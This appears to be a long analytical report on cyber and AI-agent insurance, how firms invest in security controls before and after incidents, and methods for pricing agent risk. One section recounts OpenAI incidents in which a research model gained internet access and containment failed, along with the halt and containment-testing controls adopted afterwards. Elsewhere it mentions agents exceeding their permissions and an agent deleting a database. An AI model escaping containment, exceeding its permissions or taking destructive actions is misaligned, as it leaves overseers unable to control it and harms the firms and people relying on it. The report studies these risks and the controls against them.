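Woods and Moore wrote before insurers had fully reacted to the ransomware surge. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods says that the market had rewarded low standards for two decades, until ransomware made that too expensive and created an opportunity for insurers that could judge risk well. Insurers have since agreed on some minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have lessened the surge by requiring it earlier. If so, insurers can also underspend on prevention until something goes wrong.

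Trout and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that cyber insurers now improve security. One is that insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to firms with excellent security. These discounts are larger than the ones Woods and Moore's underwriters described, but they may still be small compared with the cost of controls. A firm that pays a $40,000 premium can save at most $10,000, which would more than cover narrower tokens but only an eighth of an $80,000 monitoring system. The discount alone would justify that system only if the annual premium were at least $320,000. Many discounts also go to firms that already had the controls. Woods and Moore compare these to a cinema's student discounts, which give people little reason to enroll at a university.

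The second piece of evidence is the gap between insurers' loss ratios, the claims they pay divided by the premiums they collect. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the US, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% over several years. The gap between the lowest and highest quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware hit. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing can't explain all of this, and that choosing customers carefully, requiring controls and giving advice must also have helped.

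An insurer can produce such a gap by choosing its customers carefully, without making anyone safer. For example, 50 careful firms might each cause an average of $20,000 of claims a year, and 50 careless firms $60,000 each. A strict insurer accepts only the careful firms and charges them $40,000 each, so its loss ratio is 50%. A lax insurer accepts the careless firms and charges them $60,000 each, so its loss ratio is 100%. The gap is 50 percentage points, but total claims are still $4 million a year, the same as if neither insurer had screened its customers.

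Luck also explains some of the gap between the top and bottom quartiles. Each quartile contains only five of the 20 groups, and ranking them by their results guarantees some gap. A few huge claims can easily move an insurer from one of these quartiles to the other, especially in a year like 2020.

The third piece of evidence is a survey of German businesses, which Trout and colleagues take from a report by the insurer Allianz. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. But insured firms may have had better security to begin with, and insurers may have turned away the riskiest applicants after the ransomware surge. Either could slow the growth of losses among insured firms without any firm improving its controls. However, firms that expect trouble also have more reason to buy insurance (adverse selection). If they did so in Germany,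 the survey would understate what insurers achieved.

A better test would follow firms before and after their insurer started to require a control, and compare them with similar firms whose insurers did not yet require it. Insurers have the records for such a study, and could run one as they start to require agent controls.

### Simulated firms with and without insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 firms in 11 industries over 300 days to test the effect of AI insurance. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides for each firm whether to use AI, which of four vendors to buy it from and, in one version, whether to insure it. To make the losses realistic, the researchers had an AI agent carry out over 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in a sandbox, and used software to convert its failures into monetary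 losses. They ran each version three times from matching starting points.

By the end, 84.38% of firms used AI in the version with insurance, compared with 74.97% in the version without it, a difference of about 28 firms out of 300. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 per run with insurance and 4.33 without it, or 4 and 13 in total across the three runs.

These percentages measure AI adoption, and the simulation doesn't show whether firms adopt more controls. If real firms behaved the same way, insurance would lead them to use more agents, and total losses could rise unless the agents also became safer. The simulation holds moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so it leaves out two of the main reasons to doubt that insurers reduce risk.

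The design also favors insurance. Each firm has a memory of past losses, which an uninsured loss strengthens and a paid claim weakens. The language model is given this memory when it makes decisions, so it's not surprising that insured firms are more willing to use AI. The same model plays all 300 managers. The three runs show how much the results vary by chance within the simulation, but not whether a real finance director would decide the same way.

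### Insurers that look and insurers that don't

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, uses a theoretical model to study what an insurer adds by monitoring its customers. In the model, professional firms, such as accountants, let AI do the work and rely on people to catch its mistakes. Clients can't tell from a polished report whether those people still have the skill to catch them. The firm can reassure clients by promising to pay damages if a mistake gets through. This promise costs a firm with skilled staff less, because it expects to pay less often, so clients can treat a promise of large damages as a sign of skill.

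The promise is only believable up to the amount that the firm and its insurer can pay. Bauer calculates how much the promise can do to distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones, measured in money. The maximum is

*W + (1 + λ)qK*

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the amount the insurer can pay, *q* is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the staff are, and λ is the insurer's markup. Suppose the firm has $1 million, the insurer can pay $10 million and the markup is 20%. If the insurer never audits, the maximum is $1 million, the same as with no insurer at all. If its audits work half the time, the maximum is $7 million. An insurer that doesn't look charges skilled and unskilled firms the same price, so clients learn nothing from the part of the promise that it backs.

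Insurance also reduces a firm's reward for keeping its staff in practice, since the insurer bears part of the cost of their mistakes. Monitoring restores only part of that reward, because skilled firms no longer subsidize unskilled ones through their premiums but still pay the insurer's markup.

An invoice agent's human approver is a fallback of this kind. A clerk who has approved 5,000 correct payments in a row may no longer read them closely, but the firm will still report on its questionnaire that a person approves every payment. An insurer could check whether the clerk is still reading by adding a few forged invoices to the queue. Bauer offers no data for the model, which concerns promises to clients more than controls on agents, but it gives a precise reason to expect little from insurers that rely on questionnaires. It also raises a complication for insurers that do test, since clients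 who can see enough of the audit results no longer need the promise to judge the firm's skill.

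## Do firms invest before their first incident?

If laws, customers and insurers already pushed firms hard enough, firms would have controls in place before their first incident, and the incident would change little. In cybersecurity, researchers have tested this by comparing what firms bought before and after an attack. The evidence on AI agents is much thinner and comes mostly from surveys.

### What ransomware victims bought

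In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) studied 102 American organizations that publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. They paired each one with an organization that had not disclosed an attack but was of similar size and in the same narrow industry. They then used a commercial database to see which security products all 204 had in 2018 and in 2022.

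The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change at the other firms from the change at the attacked firms and treats what is left as the effect of the attack. This accounts for the general rise in security purchases over those years, which a simple before-and-after comparison would not. It also accounts for any difference between the two groups from the start, which a comparison in 2022 alone would miss.

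One measure in the study is how many of five security functions a firm covers with at least one product. The functions come from the US standards agency NIST, and they are to identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Attacked firms went from 1.54 functions to 2.42, and the others went from 1.51 to 1.93. The estimated effect of an attack is therefore

*(2.42 − 1.54) − (1.93 − 1.51) = 0.46*

which becomes 0.47 without the rounding. It is as if about half of the attacked firms had each added one function that they would otherwise have lacked.

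| Average per firm | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Estimated effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core product categories (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All product categories (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Security products in total | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.51 (not significant) |

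The four core categories are firewalls, identity and access management, protection for individual computers, and tools that collect and analyze security logs. Firms that escaped attack added nothing in these categories on average, even though ransomware surged during those years. This is probably the study's strongest evidence for the view that firms wait to be attacked before they invest.

The estimated rise in total products was large but imprecise, and it was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 products, so attacked firms may still have bought more products than the others. A bigger sample might have settled the question. Hajizada and colleagues care more about breadth, since a third firewall adds to the total without covering anything new.

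A difference-in-differences estimate is reliable only if the attacked firms would have changed as much as the others had they not been attacked. Researchers usually check this using several years of data from before the event, but this study has only one. Firms that were growing fast or moving their business online might have been both more attractive to attackers and more likely to buy security, which would make the estimate too high. Some of the comparison firms may also have been attacked without disclosing it, which would make the estimate too low.

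The unattacked firms gained an average of 0.42 functions and more than two products, which suggests investment before an incident. Some of those products may not have been new, though, because the database changed its product categories between 2018 and 2022 and probably expanded its coverage. These changes matter less for the comparison between attacked and unattacked firms because they affected both groups. The study also does not establish that the attack was each victim's first. In the database as a whole, only 2% of sites had products for all five functions in 2022, though the database may miss some products.

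Attacked firms also moved toward established vendors. Hajizada and colleagues counted products from the five vendors with the largest market shares and products from vendors that sell in at least two security categories. Both counts rose significantly more at attacked firms.

I would put less weight on this result, if only because of the arithmetic behind it.

Products from the multi-category vendors rose from 0.76 to 7.31 per attacked firm and from 1.04 to 7.25 per unattacked firm, so the attacked firms started with slightly fewer and ended with about the same number. The significant result comes from a logarithmic scale, on which going from no such products to one counts nearly seven times as much as going from one to two. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the table above, because in 2022 the average attacked firm had 7.57 products from the largest vendors but only 6.51 security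 products in total.

### Hiring, lawyers and budgets

Hiring is another sign of investment. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compares online job advertisements from 1,435 American organizations that had a data breach with those from about 87,600 that had none on record. It covers the six months before and after each organization's first recorded breach, so it comes closer to studying a "first incident" than the ransomware study does.

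After a breach, an organization was 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month. The increase was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three. Organizations didn't advertise more unrelated jobs after a breach, and they didn't advertise more cybersecurity jobs if the breach involved only lost devices or paper documents. Both results suggest that the breach caused the hiring.

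The effect is real but small. Breached organizations were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff, who deal with the consequences of a breach but do little to prevent another. Bana and colleagues later valued the extra hiring in all three fields at about $62,000 a year in wages per organization, which would hardly pay for one experienced security specialist. Job advertisements don't capture contractors or retrained employees, so the full response may have been larger.

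Publicity seems to change what firms hire for. When news coverage and online searches about a breach jumped, firms shifted their hiring toward security staff and away from lawyers and publicists. Service companies accounted for nearly all of this response, and goods producers, including manufacturers, showed no shift. But only about 57 of the breached organizations produced goods, so this is weak evidence that a manufacturer would ignore a breach.

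In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) used company accounts to compare listed American companies that had cyber incidents, 338 incidents in all, with similar companies that had none. Selling, general and administrative costs were about 7% higher two quarters after the incident, or roughly $35 million for a company that spends $500 million a quarter on them. Those costs include legal fees and customer notices as well as security, so the accounts don't show how much companies spent on prevention.

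The response depended on the type of incident. After data breaches, companies borrowed more and their assets grew. After ransomware attacks, their earnings fell, but they showed no comparable investment. Hajizada and colleagues, however, found that ransomware victims broadened their security. Both findings can be right, because the median company in the accounting study had nearly $6 billion in assets, and a new backup system would be too small to notice on a balance sheet of that size.

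An incident can also make a firm more cautious about buying anything new. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, found that firms invested more intensively in information technology after a breach but cut back on new IT investments. They describe two tendencies, to learn from failure and to resist change under threat. A firm whose agent deletes a database may likewise spend heavily on backups but cancel its next agent project and the controls planned for that project.

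Firms are also more likely to raise security spending when a breach was expensive and an outsider discovered it, according to research cited by Hajizada and colleagues. That research used a British government survey from 2018 to 2020, in which firms placed the cost of their most disruptive breach on a twelve-step scale. Each step up raised the odds of extra spending by about 69% if an outsider had found the breach, but by only 12% if the firm had found it. The difference between those two figures is not significant by the usual two-sided test, but it is plausible, because a firm that learns of its breach from a customer also learns that its monitoring doesn't work.

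### Firms that act without being hit

Some firms prepare before their first incident. In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) examined listed American companies before any breach and found that those at higher risk strengthened their defenses, bought cyber insurance, held more cash or combined these measures. Among companies without cyber insurance, higher risk was associated with higher spending at the lower end of the spending range. Insured companies showed no significant increase, which is consistent with concerns about moral hazard.

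The evidence on spending is indirect because companies rarely report what they spend on information technology. Oyima-Antseleve used administrative and research costs as stand-ins, but most of that money has nothing to do with security. In the same study, companies' outside security ratings tended to worsen in the months before a breach, partly because the companies were slower to install software updates.

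Firms hold more cash after a breach, a precaution that helps them survive an incident but doesn't prevent one. According to *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, breached firms raised their cash from 23% of assets to nearly 27% and kept it high for up to three years. They did so only when the attack hit the listed parent company, not an unlisted subsidiary. An attack on a subsidiary may cost less or attract less attention.

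Firms can also learn from incidents at other firms. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that after data breaches at peer companies, companies that had not been breached had fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the financial statements could go undetected. This is evidence that the companies improved their controls and didn't just change what they disclosed, although internal control covers much more than cybersecurity.

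Something similar happened with agents in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records and find incidents it had missed. Anthropic had unusually good reason to react because it ran the same kind of test. A firm with a very different use for agents, such as a furniture maker that uses one to handle invoices, would have had to work out for itself whether the news applied.

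### What surveys show about agents

In March 2026 the consulting firm BCG and GLG, a company that connects clients with experts, surveyed 302 heads of cybersecurity. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports that the median organization had one AI-specific control in use, but only 70 of the 302 answered that question. Among their organizations, 41% had formal AI governance, 31% managed and regularly replaced the passwords and tokens that software uses, 23% monitored or logged their agents, and 17% had guardrails on agents' actions. The 23% is only 16 organizations, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

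Cybersecurity budgets grew by 12% in 2025, more than the 7% BCG had found firms expecting, so a general freeze on security spending doesn't explain the lack of controls. Firms had many other uses for the money, including cloud systems and data protection.

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots, surveyed 300 security leaders about agents, and Sutherland (2026) reports the results in *Funding Has Limited Security Readiness*. Kroll, a risk adviser that helps companies respond to breaches, commissioned a survey of 1,000 security decision-makers in ten countries in late 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published two surveys five days apart in April 2026: *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, and *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), commissioned by Token Security, which sells identity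 controls for software and agents.

| Survey | Incidents | Controls or spending |
|---|---|---|
| BCG and GLG | 89% reported AI-enabled attacks in the past year | Median of one AI control in use |
| Arkose Labs | 97% expect a material agent-driven security or fraud incident within a year | About 6% of security budgets go to agent risk |
| Kroll | 76% had a security incident involving AI in two years | 13% of AI budgets go to security testing |
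| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 47% had a security incident involving an agent | 53% said agents sometimes or occasionally exceed their permissions |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year | 66% reported clear guardrails on what agents may do |

The incident figures mostly measure different things. An "AI-enabled attack" in BCG's survey can be a criminal using AI to write a convincing email to a firm that has no agents. Kroll counts incidents involving any AI application or model. The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys both ask about agents, but their figures still differ by 18 percentage points. All of the sponsors sell products or services for the problem they asked about, though that alone wouldn't explain why two of them got such different answers.

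The figures on controls vary even more. In the survey for Token Security, 66% reported clear guardrails, while only 17% in BCG's had guardrails in use. Respondents can fairly call their guardrails clear if a policy describes them, even if no software enforces them. Similarly, IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of 113 security chiefs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. In the Token Security survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

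Arkose Labs' figures of 97% and 6% don't show that firms spend too little. For a firm with a $10 million security budget, 6% is $600,000. If the firm is 97% sure of an incident, then under the 37% ceiling in Gordon and Loeb's model, $600,000 is too much unless the incident would cost more than about $1.7 million. The survey doesn't report how large a loss the respondents had in mind. Kroll's 13% has the same problem, and it is a share of AI budgets rather than security budgets.

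### Why these surveys can't show what caused the spending

Each of these surveys is a cross-section, looking at many firms at a single point in time. To learn whether incidents cause spending on controls, a researcher needs to know which came first, because controls also affect incidents.

Imagine 100 firms, of which 40 buy agent controls in advance and 60 don't. Four of the 40 early buyers and 30 of the other 60 then have an incident. Half of those 30 buy controls afterwards, and no other firm does. A later survey would find incidents at 19 of the 55 firms with controls (35%) and 15 of the 45 without (33%). In this example, controls prevented most incidents among the early buyers, and incidents prompted half of the unprotected victims to buy controls, but the surveyor might conclude from the similar rates that incidents and controls are unrelated.

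Small changes to the example could reverse the relationship. In Kroll's survey, 89% of organizations with very low security maturity had an AI-related incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. But some of the mature organizations may have become mature because of an earlier incident, so incidents could still have led to a lot of their spending. A firm that logs its agents will also notice incidents that other firms miss, which makes it look worse in a survey.

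According to the Cloud Security Alliance's summary for Token Security, organizations are prioritizing monitoring, risk management and permission control "as a result" of incidents. That may be true, but the published percentages don't establish it. Surveying the same firms again a year later would help, especially if it recorded the month of each purchase and each incident.

### How OpenAI responded to its incidents

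The order of events at OpenAI is known. The company discovered the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026), it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on 18 August. A research model then gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

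*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls OpenAI built. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

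OpenAI already had controls before its first incident, so it seems to fit only partly the pattern in which a firm invests after something goes wrong. It had isolated its test models from the internet, but the isolation failed. OpenAI learned from that incident that it needed stronger controls, and the September lapse shows that it still had more to learn. Both pauses were expensive controls because researchers and computers had to wait.

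The halt system is fast by human standards, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Someone also has to order the halt, and OpenAI's staff had taken weeks to understand the first signs of trouble. Continual testing may therefore be the more important change, because if the tests are good enough, OpenAI can find a weakness before a model uses it to escape.

It's hard to say how much of this OpenAI did because of the incidents themselves. Members of Congress had introduced a shutdown bill in July, and the European Commission was asking questions by October. An incident at a well-known company draws pressure from regulators and customers, so we would expect much the same response whether the company was learning from the incident or reacting to that pressure. OpenAI also controls its own models and computers, while most deployers would have to ask a supplier for a 35-second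 shut-off.

### Too little spending or sensible delay

The rise in security spending after an attack could mean that firms had sensibly been waiting for information, which the attack provided, or that they had underestimated the danger and then corrected their mistake. The ransomware study can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record what each firm believed beforehand or what each control would have cost.

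After being attacked, firms broadened their coverage across several functions, including basics such as firewalls and log analysis. This suggests that many had been short of protection in general, because a firm that was waiting to learn where its weakest point was should repair that point first. But the attack may also have taught them that attackers were more active than they had thought, which would make a broad response reasonable.

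The extra coverage was still there in 2022, about two to four years after the attacks. A brief panic would probably have faded by then, but it's too soon to rule out the slow decline that followed floods in the study of American homeowners.

For agents, the cost of the missing controls is more informative. Firms have little reason to delay cheap steps such as replacing old tokens or keeping a log, yet most of the 70 organizations that answered BCG's question had neither in full use. Thirty-seven percent were piloting agent monitoring, as a firm would if it wanted to learn before committing. Delay is harder to justify for the 36% that only had monitoring "on radar", since without a log they may learn nothing while they wait.

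The surveys show few signs that security managers are too optimistic, since 97% of them expect a serious incident within a year. Any shortfall in investment must have another cause. Security managers may have failed to persuade the people who set the budget. In Kroll's survey, three obstacles made up 40% of the barriers to investment in AI security: unclear returns, executives' poor understanding of AI risks and a belief that current measures were enough. Unclear returns could be a good reason to wait, and the other two obstacles sound more like mistakes, but Kroll's published summary doesn't give separate figures for the three.

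None of this evidence measures the losses that fall on outsiders, such as the renters who arrived to find no record of their bookings.

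## Can insurers price losses caused by agents?

An insurer that covers claims by outsiders has to estimate how much an agent's mistakes will cost those outsiders, even if the deployer never does. It has little evidence to use, because few known incidents have a dollar figure for the loss and agents are changing too quickly for old claims to be a reliable guide. So far, most insurers haven't set a price for covering agents.

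### Cover that nobody priced

Most insurance for agents is still silent cover, meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude the losses agents cause. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to hacking about twenty years ago, when insurers realized that ordinary property and liability policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced. They then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

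A firm with silent cover can't be sure that its policy covers losses caused by an agent. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent sends $60,000 to a thief. The firm could claim on its cyber policy, but the insurer might reply that nobody broke into a computer system. It could claim on its crime policy, but that may pay only when a fraudster deceives an employee. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that silent wording could lead to disputes across cyber, third-party and errors-and-omissions (E&O) cover, which pays for professional mistakes. Silent cover also doesn't reward good controls, since the firm pays the same premium with or without them.

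Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional exclusions that Verisk introduced in January 2026. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms behind most American general liability policies.

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if generative AI is the source |
|---|---|---|
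| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition even if it is used to move money.

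However, the forms don't affect coverage for the most typical agent losses. General liability insurance pays for harm to other people, so it never covered the manufacturer's own $60,000 loss. It probably wouldn't have covered the bookings PocketOS lost either, because the standard policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. The forms also don't change cyber, crime or E&O policies. They matter more if, for example, an agent that controls warehouse equipment injures somebody.

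Some insurers' own exclusions are much broader. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", which could let it refuse a claim because a supplier used AI. Trout and colleagues report that Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions too. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through E&O policies as well as general liability. The E&O exclusions affect deployers more, because many claims for a customer's financial losses would fall under E&O.

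It's less clear how many firms have lost cover. A founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms immediately. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. That seems few for a country with millions of businesses, but one set of records may not cover the whole market.

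### Policies that name AI losses

A firm that loses silent cover can look for affirmative cover. These policies differ in what triggers a payment and how closely the insurer examines the agent.

| Seller | What triggers a payment | What the seller examines |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | An "AI incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority; pays the firm's own losses and claims by others | How the firm monitors its AI tools, how much they can do alone and what controls govern them |
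| Testudo, as planned before launch | Claims by others over AI errors, copyright, defamation, injury, damage or leaked data | The company promised no invasive audits |
| Armilla and Munich Re | An AI model performing worse than expected | The model's performance before cover starts |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, such as false output and leaked data | Compliance with its own standard, with tests at least every quarter |

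Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, put the highest limits on standalone AI policies at $50 million. They think the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times that much coverage. They call the early products expensive but don't give prices.

Cowbell's policy is the closest match for an ordinary deployer. It is for small and medium-sized American businesses and starts on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It may cover money that an agent sends to the wrong place, the cost of isolating the agent and investigating, and usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. In one of the company's examples, described in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), an accounts payable agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders. A supplier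 then goes into liquidation, and the firm can't recover all of its money.

Several of Cowbell's triggers depend on the firm already having controls. An agent can't act "without required approval" at a firm that never required approval. Such a firm would have to claim under another trigger, such as inaccurate output, and might find it harder to show that anything had gone wrong.

Neither report of the launch gives the policy's coverage limit or premium. The premium may stay private, because Cowbell is selling the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, and insurers that sell this way generally don't have to file their rates with state regulators. If one of these insurers fails, state funds usually won't pay its customers' claims.

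Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to combine control and insurance. It raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A seller that pays for losses its monitoring fails to prevent has a good reason to monitor well, but only up to the amount it can pay.

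Demand looks strong, at least in surveys. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an international association of insurers, in which over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI. More than two thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a firm that now pays $40,000 a year, a 10% increase is only $4,000. Saying yes in a survey also doesn't commit a firm to buying, and the question covered generative AI in general, including chatbots that can't spend money or delete a database.

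### Building up a premium

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing an agent:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × safeguards × sector × accumulation)/(1 − profit margin)*

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss. The safeguards factor reflects the system's design and controls, and the sector factor reflects where the agent works. The accumulation factor is a charge for accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims from many customers at once.

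If a larger version of the invoice agent makes 100,000 payments a year, and one in 10,000 goes to a fraudster and costs $40,000, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. These figures and the other factors in this example are invented.

| Step | With good safeguards | Without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Safeguards factor of 0.75 | $300,000 | no change |
| Sector factor of 1.5 | $450,000 | $600,000 |
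| Accumulation factor of 1.3 | $585,000 | $780,000 |
| Premium after a 20% margin | $731,250 | $975,000 |

The discount for the safeguards saves the firm $243,750 a year, which it can spend on the safeguards themselves. If human approval costs $3 a payment, approving the riskiest 10,000 payments would cost $30,000. Approving all 100,000 would cost $300,000, which is more than the discount alone would cover.

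A discount of 25% may still be too small. In the original invoice example, requiring approval for the riskiest tenth of payments prevented 45% of the expected loss. An accurate safeguards factor would be 0.55, which gives a premium of $536,250. With a factor of 0.75, the premium is $195,000 a year higher, and the insurer keeps the difference unless a competitor offers a better price.

The formula could also count a safeguard twice. If testers measure how often the agent fails with the approval step switched on, the probability already reflects that step. Taking another 25% off for the step would make the premium too low. The insurer needs to either test the agent without the safeguard or leave it out of the later factor.

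Estimating how often an agent will fail is probably the hardest part. With so few past claims, the insurer has to rely on tests, but an agent that processes 1,000 test invoices without a mistake could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the expected loss would be $12 million. The insurer would need about 30,000 clean tests to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. Software can run that many tests cheaply, but somebody has to make the test invoices as varied and deceptive as real ones.

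Severity is somewhat easier to estimate. A leaked customer list costs about the same whether an agent or an employee leaked it, so an insurer can use figures from older kinds of claims. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure exposure by how much work the agent does rather than by the firm's revenue, because a large company may use one agent occasionally while a small one runs hundreds all day.

### From a trace to a premium

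Xu and colleagues want to price each task separately, using the agent's trace, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. In their worked example, a coding agent fixes how some software reads dates and then updates a live database. Of the ten actions in the trace, only the code edit and the database update change anything.

The method begins by scoring each action. The update's irreversibility is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other inputs, also on that scale, are the spread of possible damage (0.70), uncertainty (0.40), timing (0.80) and how clearly a loss would trace back to the action (0.90). The update's score is

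*0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) ≈ 0.621*

The edit scores 0.081, because the firm could easily undo it, and the other eight actions score zero. The average score is therefore 0.070. A single dangerous action would almost disappear in that average, so the method gives 40% of the weight to the worst part of the trace:

*trace score = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 ≈ 0.290*

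An S-shaped curve turns this score into a claim probability:

*probability = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6 × 0.290)) ≈ 22.1%*

The amount at stake is $29,200, which makes the expected loss $6,453. Xu and colleagues estimate the tail loss, here the average over the worst 5% of cases, at $18,327. They then add a small margin, a charge for the tail loss and a $50 fee:

*premium = 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324*

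A real policy would reduce the insurer's share of the loss. Suppose the customer pays the first $2,000 and 20% of the rest, and the insurer expects to reduce payments by 10% because the cause isn't always clear. The expected payment falls to 0.221 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $27,200, or about $4,300.

Few firms would pay thousands of dollars to insure one database repair. It is better to have someone check the update before it runs. The paper puts the cost of an engineer's review at $80, so a review is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by just over 1%. The method would stop the agent at this step because the estimated probability has passed 15% and the action is hard to reverse.

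The result depends heavily on how the insurer measures the worst part of the trace. The example uses the single worst action, but elsewhere the paper uses the worst fifth of actions, which would be two of the ten here. Their average score is 0.351, which would lower the claim probability to about 13% and allow the agent to run the update. An insurer would need to settle such details before anyone signed a contract.

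### How well the method works

Xu and colleagues tested their prices in five runs of 5,000 simulated tasks each. When every user of a product paid the same price, the average pricing error was $17,700 per task. Pricing from the trace reduced the error to $569.

This is a large improvement, but the simulation makes it fairly easy to achieve. It sets each task's true chance of failure, then generates a trace from that number with some random noise. The resulting scores rank tasks by risk almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.948.

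Real traces are much less informative. Given one failed and one successful run from a set of 5,000 recorded coding-agent runs, the method would pick the failed one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network. A run counted as failed if the agent didn't fix the software bug, which usually harms nobody, so the test provides little evidence about insurance claims.

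The researchers also applied the method to 1,000 real coding traces to see whether it could reduce losses. Better prices alone left the tail loss unchanged, because a premium only determines who pays for it, but adding controls reduced the tail loss by 72%.

| Control | Share of tasks interrupted | Tail loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Interrupt every delete, database or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
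| Interrupt when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

Choosing which actions to interrupt by their expected cost therefore did better than a list of forbidden tools, with fewer interruptions. But the researchers calculated the 72% from an assumption about how much loss an intervention prevents. They did not stop the agents and measure the damage avoided.

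The losses are assumptions too, since no insurer supplied claims from AI agents. The researchers assigned dollar amounts by rule and checked the scale against 31 public cases, including Air Canada's chatbot dispute and a 2024 cyberattack on the health payments company Change Healthcare, with a projected cost of $2.3 billion. An expert reviewed the labels on 300 traces and accepted 295 without changes. This suggests the rules are sensible, but it can't establish whether a given mistake costs $5,000 or $50,000. Xu and colleagues say their results compare pricing methods and aren't final insurance rates.

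Their solvency results are less encouraging. They simulated an insurer's business for one period to test whether premiums would cover claims and administrative costs without outside capital. Premiums set by an existing formula were enough in only 1.7% of cases. Adding a charge of 30% of each task's tail loss, as in the database example, raised this to 23.8%. Charging the full tail loss raised it to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance because it was so expensive. In the database example, the premium would rise to about $25,150 to insure a loss of $29,200.

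Controls can make more tasks worth insuring. When insurers charged for the full tail loss, controls raised the share of simulated tasks worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%. On the real coding traces, the share rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%.

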